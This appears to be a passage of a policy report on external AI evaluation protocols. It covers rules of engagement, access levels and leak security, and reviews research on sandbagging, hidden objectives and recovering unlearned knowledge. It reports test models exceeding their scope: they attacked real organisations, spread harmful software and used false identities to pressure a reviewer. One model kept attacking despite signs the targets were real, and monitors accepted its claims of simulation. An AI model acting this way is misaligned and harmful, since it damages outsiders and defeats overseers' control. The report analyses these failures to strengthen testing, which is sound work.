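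Dangerous findings might include a universal jailbreak or an unknown flaw in widely used software. TIBER-EU requires testers to protect information at least as strictly as the bank they are testing does, and their contracts cover destroying data and reporting breaches. Everyone refers to the bank by a code name. An AI protocol should specify who receives a dangerous finding, where they store it and when they delete it. These rules don't settle whether testers may later publish the finding.

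The last terms cover retesting and closure. The assessor first retests any repairs. Closure then includes deleting passwords, shutting down accounts and searching the logs for anything the testers missed. The test ends with an attestation for the exact version tested.

### What carries over from banks to AI

Most of the bank framework's division of responsibility would work for AI. The tested company manages the risks, an independent person checks the process, and the contract forbids specific acts in advance. Leg-ups would also be useful, because an AI agent stuck on an impossible task may start looking for solutions outside the test's scope. Mutual recognition could save developers from repeating the same test for several governments, if those governments first agreed on a method.

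Secrecy carries over only in part to tests of AI models. There is little point in hiding a test of a model's raw abilities from the developer, which has to supply the model. But a test of whether the developer's staff would notice someone misusing the model should be kept secret from the team that monitors accounts. A few senior people at the developer could act as the control team.

The timetable for testing banks doesn't suit AI models. A bank can spend six months planning a test and then wait years for the next one, while a developer may release several models in a year, so AI tests will probably have to be shorter. AI scrutiny also has no one with the test manager's general power to refuse to recognise a test.

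The biggest difference between a human red team exercise and a cyber evaluation of an AI model is that a contract can bind the human testers but not the model. A human tester who finds an unlisted server can ask whether it is in scope, and knows that attacking it without permission may be a crime. In a cyber evaluation, the model carries out the attack, and nobody has yet established how well it judges scope, so the limits on the test have to hold even if the model ignores them.

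### A worked test (illustration)

The following test is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. A developer asks an assessor whether its unreleased model could help a moderately skilled criminal break into a medium-sized company.

During scoping, the two organisations agree on a test network of 12 machines belonging to an invented company. The flag is a marked file on the company's database server. They settle on one model version and decide to test it first without its cyber safeguards. They agree that a success rate reliably above 5% will delay the release until new safeguards are in place. They plan 60 independent runs, which have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success if the true rate is 5%.

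The company hosting the range, the assessor's director and an executive at the developer sign the rules to authorise the test. The rules list the 12 machines that may be attacked and state that nobody has permission to attack anything else. The model's instructions contain the same list.

**Preparation.** The assessor builds the range. An engineer from the developer tries to reach the internet from inside it and fails, as intended. A human expert captures the flag by the intended route, which proves that the task is possible. The team also checks that the invented company's name does not belong to anyone.

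**Testing.** During the 23rd run, the model tries to contact an address outside the range. The network blocks the attempt, the monitoring software ends the run and the person on call pauses the test. Engineers find that a program on one machine was checking for updates, and confirm that no data left the range. Both organisations approve a restart. The assessor replaces the interrupted run and reports it separately.

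The model captures the flag unaided in 9 of the 60 completed runs, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 26%, so the result is above the agreed threshold. In another 14 runs, the model succeeds only after a planned hint. The assessor reports these runs separately because a criminal might not have the hint.

One transcript also reveals a flaw in real software that the range happened to use. The assessor restricts access to the transcript and reports the flaw to the software's maker through the contact named in the rules.

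**Retest and closure.** The developer adds safeguards and the assessor repeats the test on the version intended for release. The model fails in all 60 runs. With 95% confidence, this rules out a success rate above about 5% on this task with these instructions. A determined user might still find a jailbreak, so a red team also attacks the safeguards. Finally, the assessor searches the network logs of every run, deletes the accounts and signs an attestation that lapses if the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

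### When the targets were real

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during six test runs. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI software company. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found the six. In the worst case, a model reached several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

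All three incidents happened in or around environments built by Irregular. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed, from a January 2026 test by the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber testing, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta, another developer involved in Irregular's tests, confirmed that an evaluator's misconfiguration had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at an outside company. Meta did not confirm a press report that the model had altered the outside company's internal environment. Irregular said that the incidents involved a few customers and essentially one problem with one evaluation scenario. It said the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000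 advanced simulations.

The UK institute's case was different because its testers had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

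By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and some agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent. A protocol should require testers to clean up between runs as well as at the end.

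| | Claude in Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions to the model | Said it had no internet access, but set no limits on where to look | Did not forbid using the internet against outsiders |
| Runs with unauthorised action | Seven known, in four incidents | 10 of 122 |
| Discovery | Later searches of transcripts, up to seven months afterwards | Security alert within about three days of the first action |

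#### Who had authorised what?

Anthropic and Irregular had authorised attacks on invented targets. They had no authority to permit attacks on the real organisations and did not intend to. But none of the four prompts listed the systems in scope. One model, Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the invented target. When Anthropic later replayed parts of that run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

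A clear scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it might not have stopped Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

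AISI had authorised internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. It had not authorised deception, but it had not forbidden it either, because a ban had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed.

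#### Who was responsible for isolation?

Irregular built the environments. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Anthropic attributed the problem to a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledged that checks, live monitoring or a better review of the logs on either side could have caught it. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

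That is a reasonable attitude after an accident, but a protocol has to be more specific. The organisation that builds the environment should be responsible for isolating it, and the other organisation should have to verify the isolation and sign a record of the check. The developer should also be able to cut off the model, which normally runs on the developer's servers. In AISI's case, the institute chose the settings and ran the test, so it was mainly responsible for containment.

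This kind of isolation had received less attention than protection against other dangers. Two months before the disclosures, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) listed seven categories of security risk in outside testing, based on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. The categories included model theft, compromised passwords and accidental exposure, but none was specifically about a model attacking strangers during an authorised test.

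#### Who had to tell the victims?

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on Friday 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. It later said it had notified everyone affected in all four cases. AISI notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing its report. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

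None of these accounts mentions a rule, agreed before the tests, about who would notify whom and how quickly. Such a rule should make one organisation responsible, with the other as a backup, and set a deadline in hours. If that deadline starts at discovery, the rules also need a deadline for reviewing the logs, because the January incident was discovered only in August. An agreement between a developer and an assessor cannot settle whether the victims can claim compensation, which is a question of liability law.

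### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, internal cyber evaluations resumed after a brief pause, and external ones resumed under new conditions. Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, in which models train by trial and error, for several weeks. Most of this training was running again by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for better monitoring software. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the same pauses, based on the company's post.

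The new conditions apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access and may connect only to the model. Testers must verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is possible and have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision. In the prompt, testers must state the permitted targets and actions and phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the isolation fails, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and might mislead the model. A live monitor that has been given the scope must end any run that goes outside it and alert a person.

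These are good rules, and they address nearly every failure that Anthropic described. The monitoring condition is the hardest to meet. Irregular noted that ordinary security software flags most of what a model does in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour in its own tests. A stop rule should therefore depend on what the model does and which addresses it contacts, whatever reasons it gives.

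AISI is making similar changes, adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber ranges, checking that tasks are possible, and requiring staff to justify internet access each time. Irregular promised to document each test's set-up with its customers, check invented names before every run and review more of the models' actions by hand. A critic quoted by The Record complained that Irregular's post gave no dates, no names of people responsible for the changes and no criteria for checking them. Anthropic and AISI both asked METR for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and employees.

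The main unsettled question is when a model should have internet access. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) and Irregular both argue that a test without it may be unrealistic, because real attackers are normally online. But the solution depends on what the model needs the internet for. If it only needs to download tools, testers can put copies of them inside the range. If it needs to research a target, they can build fake websites. Open access is hard to replace only when the test measures how a model copes with the real internet, and even then testers could let it read pages without sending anything.

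Anthropic's current rule is to decide with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. Both organisations want the test to go ahead, but third parties bear much of the risk. Under TIBER-EU, the test manager from the public authority reviews the risk assessment before an attack on live systems begins. A similar outside check would be sensible for any AI test with open internet access, including tests run by public bodies, since AISI's case shows that they can also misjudge the risk.

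## Access to the model, to information and enough time

An assessor with only a chat window and a few days can follow every rule of engagement and still miss important behaviour. A protocol therefore has to specify which parts of the model the assessor can use, what the developer will disclose about the model, and how long the assessor has.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows its main terms from software testing. A tester with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the tester examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and its gradients (which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output).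 Grey-box access gives the tester only some of these internals.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, sorts testing methods into these levels.

| Access | What the tester can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, earlier versions, a helpful-only version or a switch for the safety filters | Test questions, hand-written attacks, automated searches through many prompts |
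| Grey-box | Log-probabilities, some activations, the filters' verdicts, fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Direct measurement of unlikely answers, searches for suppressed knowledge |
| White-box | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, the filters themselves | Attacks calculated from the model's internals, study of how the model represents ideas such as honesty |

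Papers draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. A protocol should therefore list the permitted methods by name, because two assessors with "grey-box access" may be able to do different things.

"Black-box" is an even looser label. It covers both a member of the public using a chat window and an assessor who has an unprotected model, can read its reasoning and can switch off the filters around it, although the assessor can learn far more.

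**Helpful-only models and filters.** A released model may refuse a dangerous request even though it could answer it. A helpful-only version shows how dangerous the model would be if someone got round the refusals. If the system also uses safety classifiers, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier intervened. An assessor who can switch the classifiers on and off can measure how much each layer of protection contributes. The assessor still has to test the released version.

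If a model gets a biology question wrong in a safety test, its chain of thought may show whether it didn't know the answer, chose to refuse, or knew the answer and gave a wrong one, which are very different results.

**Log-probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model wrongly answers "yes" to a question. With black-box access, the tester has to ask the question thousands of times and count the answers, but with log-probabilities a single query can show the chance of a "yes", even if it is only 0.01%. This works best for short answers with known wording. If the model reasons before answering, the probability depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the tester still needs many samples.

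Safety training may suppress an ability without removing it, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Fine-tuning during testing also imitates a real threat when the developer publishes the model's weights or sells a fine-tuning service.

### Information and time: AL1 to AL3

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a developer built and deployed a system. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures.

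A list of the hazardous topics in the training data suggests which abilities an assessor should look for. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain a refusal that the assessor had mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Details of the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, matter because better scaffolding can raise performance without any change to the model. Internal test results can reveal that the developer's findings differ from the assessor's.

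The paper combines model access, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access with earlier versions, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and control of the filters | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training goals, direct access to the filters |
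| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Non-public tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

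The levels are based on one interpretation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. They are a useful shorthand, but AL1 is more demanding than its "minimal" label suggests. It includes access to a model without safeguards and four working weeks, which many assessors have not had.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within reach for frontier developers, noting that companies have offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities or details of safeguards at various times. That makes AL2 plausible, though supplying each part separately is easier than supplying them all for one unreleased model just before launch.

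Each part of access also affects how useful the others are. An assessor with three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because they give more precise results from fewer samples. But one kind of access probably cannot fully replace another. Some flaws, such as a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour when a secret trigger appears, may be very hard to find from outputs, even with the full training dataset.

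### How many tries does a rare failure take?

If a model fails in 1% of tries, a tester needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate *p*, the number of tries *n* is the solution to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.95, which is *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries, the tester needs 29,956 tries.

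Such a rare failure can still matter. If users give the model a million similar tasks, it will fail about 100 times.

For short questions, 30,000 tries may take only a few hours. Testing agents takes longer, because a single task can take an hour or more. Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model at once, then matter as much as the number of days available for testing. The table below uses invented figures to show the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure when each run takes an hour and testing runs day and night.

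| Runs at the same time | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,360 runs: 29% | 13,440 runs: 74% |
| 100 | 16,800 runs: 81% | 67,200 runs: 99.9% |

In this example, raising the rate limit fivefold helps slightly more than quadrupling the length of the test. A higher limit uses more of the developer's computing power but doesn't delay the launch. A protocol should therefore state a rate limit as well as an end date. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends generous limits, even for auditors who have only black-box access.

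But a higher limit doesn't replace working time. The calculation assumes that the test works on the first day, that nobody needs to repair the software and that someone can grade thousands of transcripts. According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They can run their existing tests and find the obvious problems.

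The calculation also doesn't cover prompts that nobody tries. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 such strings. Evaluators can't search them all under any rate limit, so the worst behaviour they find by prompting shows only that the model is at least that bad.

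### Does deeper access find more?

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that outside testers of closed models, who relied mainly on black-box access and published summaries, had to guess which inputs mattered and could not study the model separately from its filters. A developer who knew the test could also correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Their paper surveyed techniques but did not test levels of access against each other.

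*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum for an audit. They work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access and show how the system really behaves. The two positions are compatible, since the paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access, a question that later experiments help answer.

#### Suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had released openly. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, which gave them 65 models to attack. Five of their 11 attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights, including by fine-tuning. They then measured how well each model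 answered multiple-choice questions about the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

The method with the best overall score cut accuracy from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a black-box tester would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. On 60 models, fine-tuning also matched or beat a prompt attack that AISI supplied and most of the research team had not seen. The fine-tuning attacks each took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, so fine-tuning access can be useful even in a short test.

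Fine-tuning can overstate the danger from a closed model, because ordinary users can't change its weights. Che and colleagues treat the difference as a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect. This is sensible if the assessor reports the fine-tuned result as an estimate of the worst case and separately reports what a user could achieve by prompting.

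#### Hidden abilities

It is harder to find out whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately hiding an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an auditing game that AISI organised with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. It trained some to score badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the ability was still there. The others did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

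In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging and missing one sandbagger. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still misjudged three of the five models.

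Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. However, training also improved some honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Assessors need to resolve that ambiguity if they want to know whether the model deceives its testers, but may not need to if they only want to know how dangerous it could be.

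The improvement between phases can't be attributed to access alone, because the models stayed the same and the blue team began the second phase with everything it had learned in the first. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often such methods work.

#### Hidden tendencies

In other experiments, researchers plant an unwanted tendency in a model and train the model not to admit it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an early game of this kind by Marks and colleagues (2025). That is encouraging, but the game covered only one model, and people can't play such a game again once they know the answer.

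*AuditBench* replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could repeat the exercise many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 tendencies in four ways, producing 56 models. Some tendencies appeared in ordinary conversation, others only in particular situations. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the hidden tendency.

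Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts in unusual formats, for example by starting the model's reply for it. White-box tools did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on those with the tougher training against confessing. One method, which adjusted the activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often led models to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

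Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that useful evidence doesn't necessarily lead the investigator to the right answer. The agent didn't use one of its optional tools in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. At other times, noisy output distracted it, or it found the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. A better investigator might therefore get more from white-box access than this one did.

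The result doesn't justify testing through the public product either. The best-performing tools needed control over the input format, which a chat window doesn't offer. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

White-box methods can sometimes detect information that a model withholds in its answers. In an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model denied knowing the user's gender while its internals showed a strong signal for the correct answer. The paper says its examples were chosen for clarity, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

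The strongest evidence supports giving assessors fine-tuning access when they need to know a model's maximum ability. The case for using white-box access to find hidden tendencies depends more on what future tools may do, and black-box access with flexible inputs is probably the better first request for that purpose.

### What research models cannot show

In these experiments, the researchers can count what a tester misses because they planted the tendency or suppressed the knowledge themselves. Nobody can do this with a commercial model, because nobody knows beforehand what a tester should find.

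The planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces in a small part of the model, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, which could make a planted tendency easier to find than one that developed over a long training process. Taylor and colleagues list reasons why their models might be easier or harder to catch than a real sandbagger. Fine-tuning may overcome a password lock more easily than a model's own strategy. But a model that has learned to underperform directly doesn't need to reason about it, so its chain of thought doesn't reveal the underperformance, and a model that plans its deception in writing might be easier to catch.

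The models in these studies are also much smaller than frontier models. Che and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the main results of *AuditBench* come from one with 70 billion. Both are openly available, so researchers could spend months refining their tools on them. An outside team testing a new closed model would have to adapt its tools during the test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. The size of the benefit on a frontier model was therefore still a guess.

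The comparison between kinds of access is more informative than the success rates. The 58% figure from *AuditBench* is not an estimate of an assessor's chance of finding a flaw in a commercial model. But if prompting can miss knowledge that a few steps of fine-tuning bring back in a small model, a developer can't take a failed prompt attack on a large model as proof that the knowledge is gone.

### What assessors have received

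*Frontier AI Auditing* found that, in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few received early or special access, usually black-box. Some system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, didn't name the outside evaluators or explain their methods.

Outside evaluators often had little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The outside evaluators of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, also had one week. Such short tests continued with much more capable models, such as OpenAI's Astra, which SecureBio had four business days to test in 2026.

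METR's review of GPT-5 in 2025 had better terms. METR had access to the chain of thought, and OpenAI formally attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which METR couldn't check for itself.

A developer's yes-or-no attestation about its internal tests gives an assessor more information, while taking the developer little time and revealing few secrets. It also makes a false answer harder to excuse later. Charnock and colleagues count such statements as the minimal level of disclosure about internal tests. The statements can't show whether the tests were any good, and "does not contradict" could cover a wide range of results. An attestation is more useful if the assessor writes the questions and the published report includes both the questions and the answers.

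Access to one model doesn't guarantee access to the next. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The previous month, AISI had published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A protocol between a developer and an assessor can't prevent a government from intervening, but it can require the developer to tell the assessor promptly about the intervention and to disclose in the system card that the test did not take place.

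In autumn 2026, some assessors gained much broader access. Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's four embedded assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. As described, this access exceeds AL3 in some respects, but only a few organisations have it, and only for selected questions.

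Access varies so much that readers need to know what access an assessor had before they can interpret a finding. Casper and colleagues made this disclosure one of their two main recommendations. Every published evaluation should state the exact model version, the number of runs, which safeguards were on, whether the testers saw the chain of thought or could fine-tune the model, and when access began and ended. It should also list what the assessor requested and didn't get. None of this requires the developer to reveal how the model works.

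### Levels of assurance

Charnock's levels describe what an assessor receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can have in an auditor's conclusion. The AALs cover the company as well as the model, so they also depend on interviews, records and the auditor's independence.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
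|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the auditor's samples; sophisticated fraud |
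| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It classes METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report as one of the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, and said that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

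AAL-2 differs from AAL-1 mainly in that the auditor checks the company's claims instead of largely accepting them. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, compares written policies with what staff describe, and checks that the audited model is the one the company has released. That last step would have helped with GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards AISI could not properly test.

Several practical obstacles hinder access. Developers and assessors often negotiate each contract from scratch. The developer needs staff to set up the access and answer questions, usually in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person, both of which other industries use. The assessor needs computing power and working tools as well as permission. The developer also has to prepare security measures against leaks.

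A longer test also makes it more likely that the results will be out of date by launch, so the assessor should start early and reserve the last few days for retesting the final version.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends preventing developers from watching or influencing the tests. This can be difficult when the model runs on the developer's servers, where it might see every prompt. A developer that learns the questions can train its next model to pass the test. At a minimum, the protocol should specify who may read the assessor's prompts and forbid the developer to use them for training.

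### Does more access justify more confidence?

Access matters most for negative results. If an assessor uses the public product to show that a model can carry out a cyberattack, the finding is valid without fine-tuning access. If the assessor finds nothing, readers need to know how much access and time the assessor had. Finding nothing in a week of prompting is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, but the evidence is stronger after months of fine-tuning and document review.

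But the auditing experiments show that stronger tools can mislead assessors. Taylor's blue team had 160 person-hours and access to activations, yet still accused every honest model. The agent in *AuditBench* did worse with some white-box tools than with none. Two assessors with the same access may deserve very different levels of trust, depending on whether they have tested their methods on models with known flaws.

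Assessors can also have deep access to the wrong thing, a mistake that more access to the same model wouldn't correct. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a company and applies it to the whole. An assessor might have full white-box access to the flagship model while a riskier internal version goes unexamined, or might test a model thoroughly on its own when the danger comes from the tools that a product gives it.

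Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly criticises tests on the final version shortly before release. Serious harm may occur while a developer is using a model internally, long before the public sees it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo was becoming an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but testing a finished model still cannot prevent an accident that happened during its training.

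Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access promised by companies produces useful results. One option would be to test the assessor as well as the model. Before the main evaluation, a third party could prepare several versions of an earlier model, some with a planted flaw and some without, and give them to the assessor with the same tools, access and deadline. The final report would include the number of flaws the assessor found and the number of clean versions it wrongly flagged. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would be only limited evidence of the assessor's ability. A poor score would be more informative, because readers would have little reason to trust a clean result on the real model from an assessor that can't find a planted flaw.

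## Giving access without leaks

Developers have a serious reason to refuse deep access, because whatever helps an assessor find a flaw could also help a thief, a competitor or a criminal. A frontier model takes enormous effort to train, but its weights are stored in a file that can be copied. Anyone who copies them can run the model without permission, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

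*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists several other dangers. An assessor who fine-tunes a model and studies its safety classifiers learns how to get round them. Log-probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and architecture. A malicious assessor could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. An assessor who reviews several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Each new assessor also gives a hostile state more passwords, laptops and employees to target, and a small nonprofit probably can't defend them as well as a large developer could.

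### Four kinds of leak

Weights, design secrets, safeguard weaknesses and hazardous knowledge need different protection, partly because they differ so much in size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the connection lets out at most a gigabyte a day, a thief needs 1,000 days to copy it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends limiting bandwidth because it makes large thefts harder to carry out and easier to detect. But a universal jailbreak or a training method fits in an email, so bandwidth limits won't stop either from leaking.

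| What could leak | How an assessor could expose it | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying them or storing them carelessly | Keeping them on the developer's servers |
| Design secrets, such as training methods | Documents, log-probabilities, staff who remember what they read | Need-to-know access, reading rooms, non-disclosure agreements |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Reports and transcripts of successful attacks | Private reporting and quick repairs |
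| Hazardous knowledge | Answers from a helpful-only model | Vetted staff, secure storage, few readers |

Hazardous knowledge needs the tightest handling, even when it has no commercial value. A working recipe for a weapon stays dangerous after it leaks, whereas a leaked jailbreak becomes much less useful once the developer fixes the weakness.

### The RUSI framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, ran the taskforce behind the report by Hurel and colleagues. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts. Google supported the project.

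The taskforce produced a matrix that rates types of access against types of security risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A "medium" rating means that the access makes the harm easier to cause, and a "low" rating means that it contributes only indirectly.

Permission to change a model's internals received the worst risk ratings. It was rated high risk for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, turning it to harmful use and keeping access after the test should have ended. Reading the internals was rated high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Even ordinary querying was rated high risk for jailbreaks. Its theft risk was rated medium, because a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers (distillation). The public can already query a released model, so the querying ratings somewhat weaken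 the case for secrecy.

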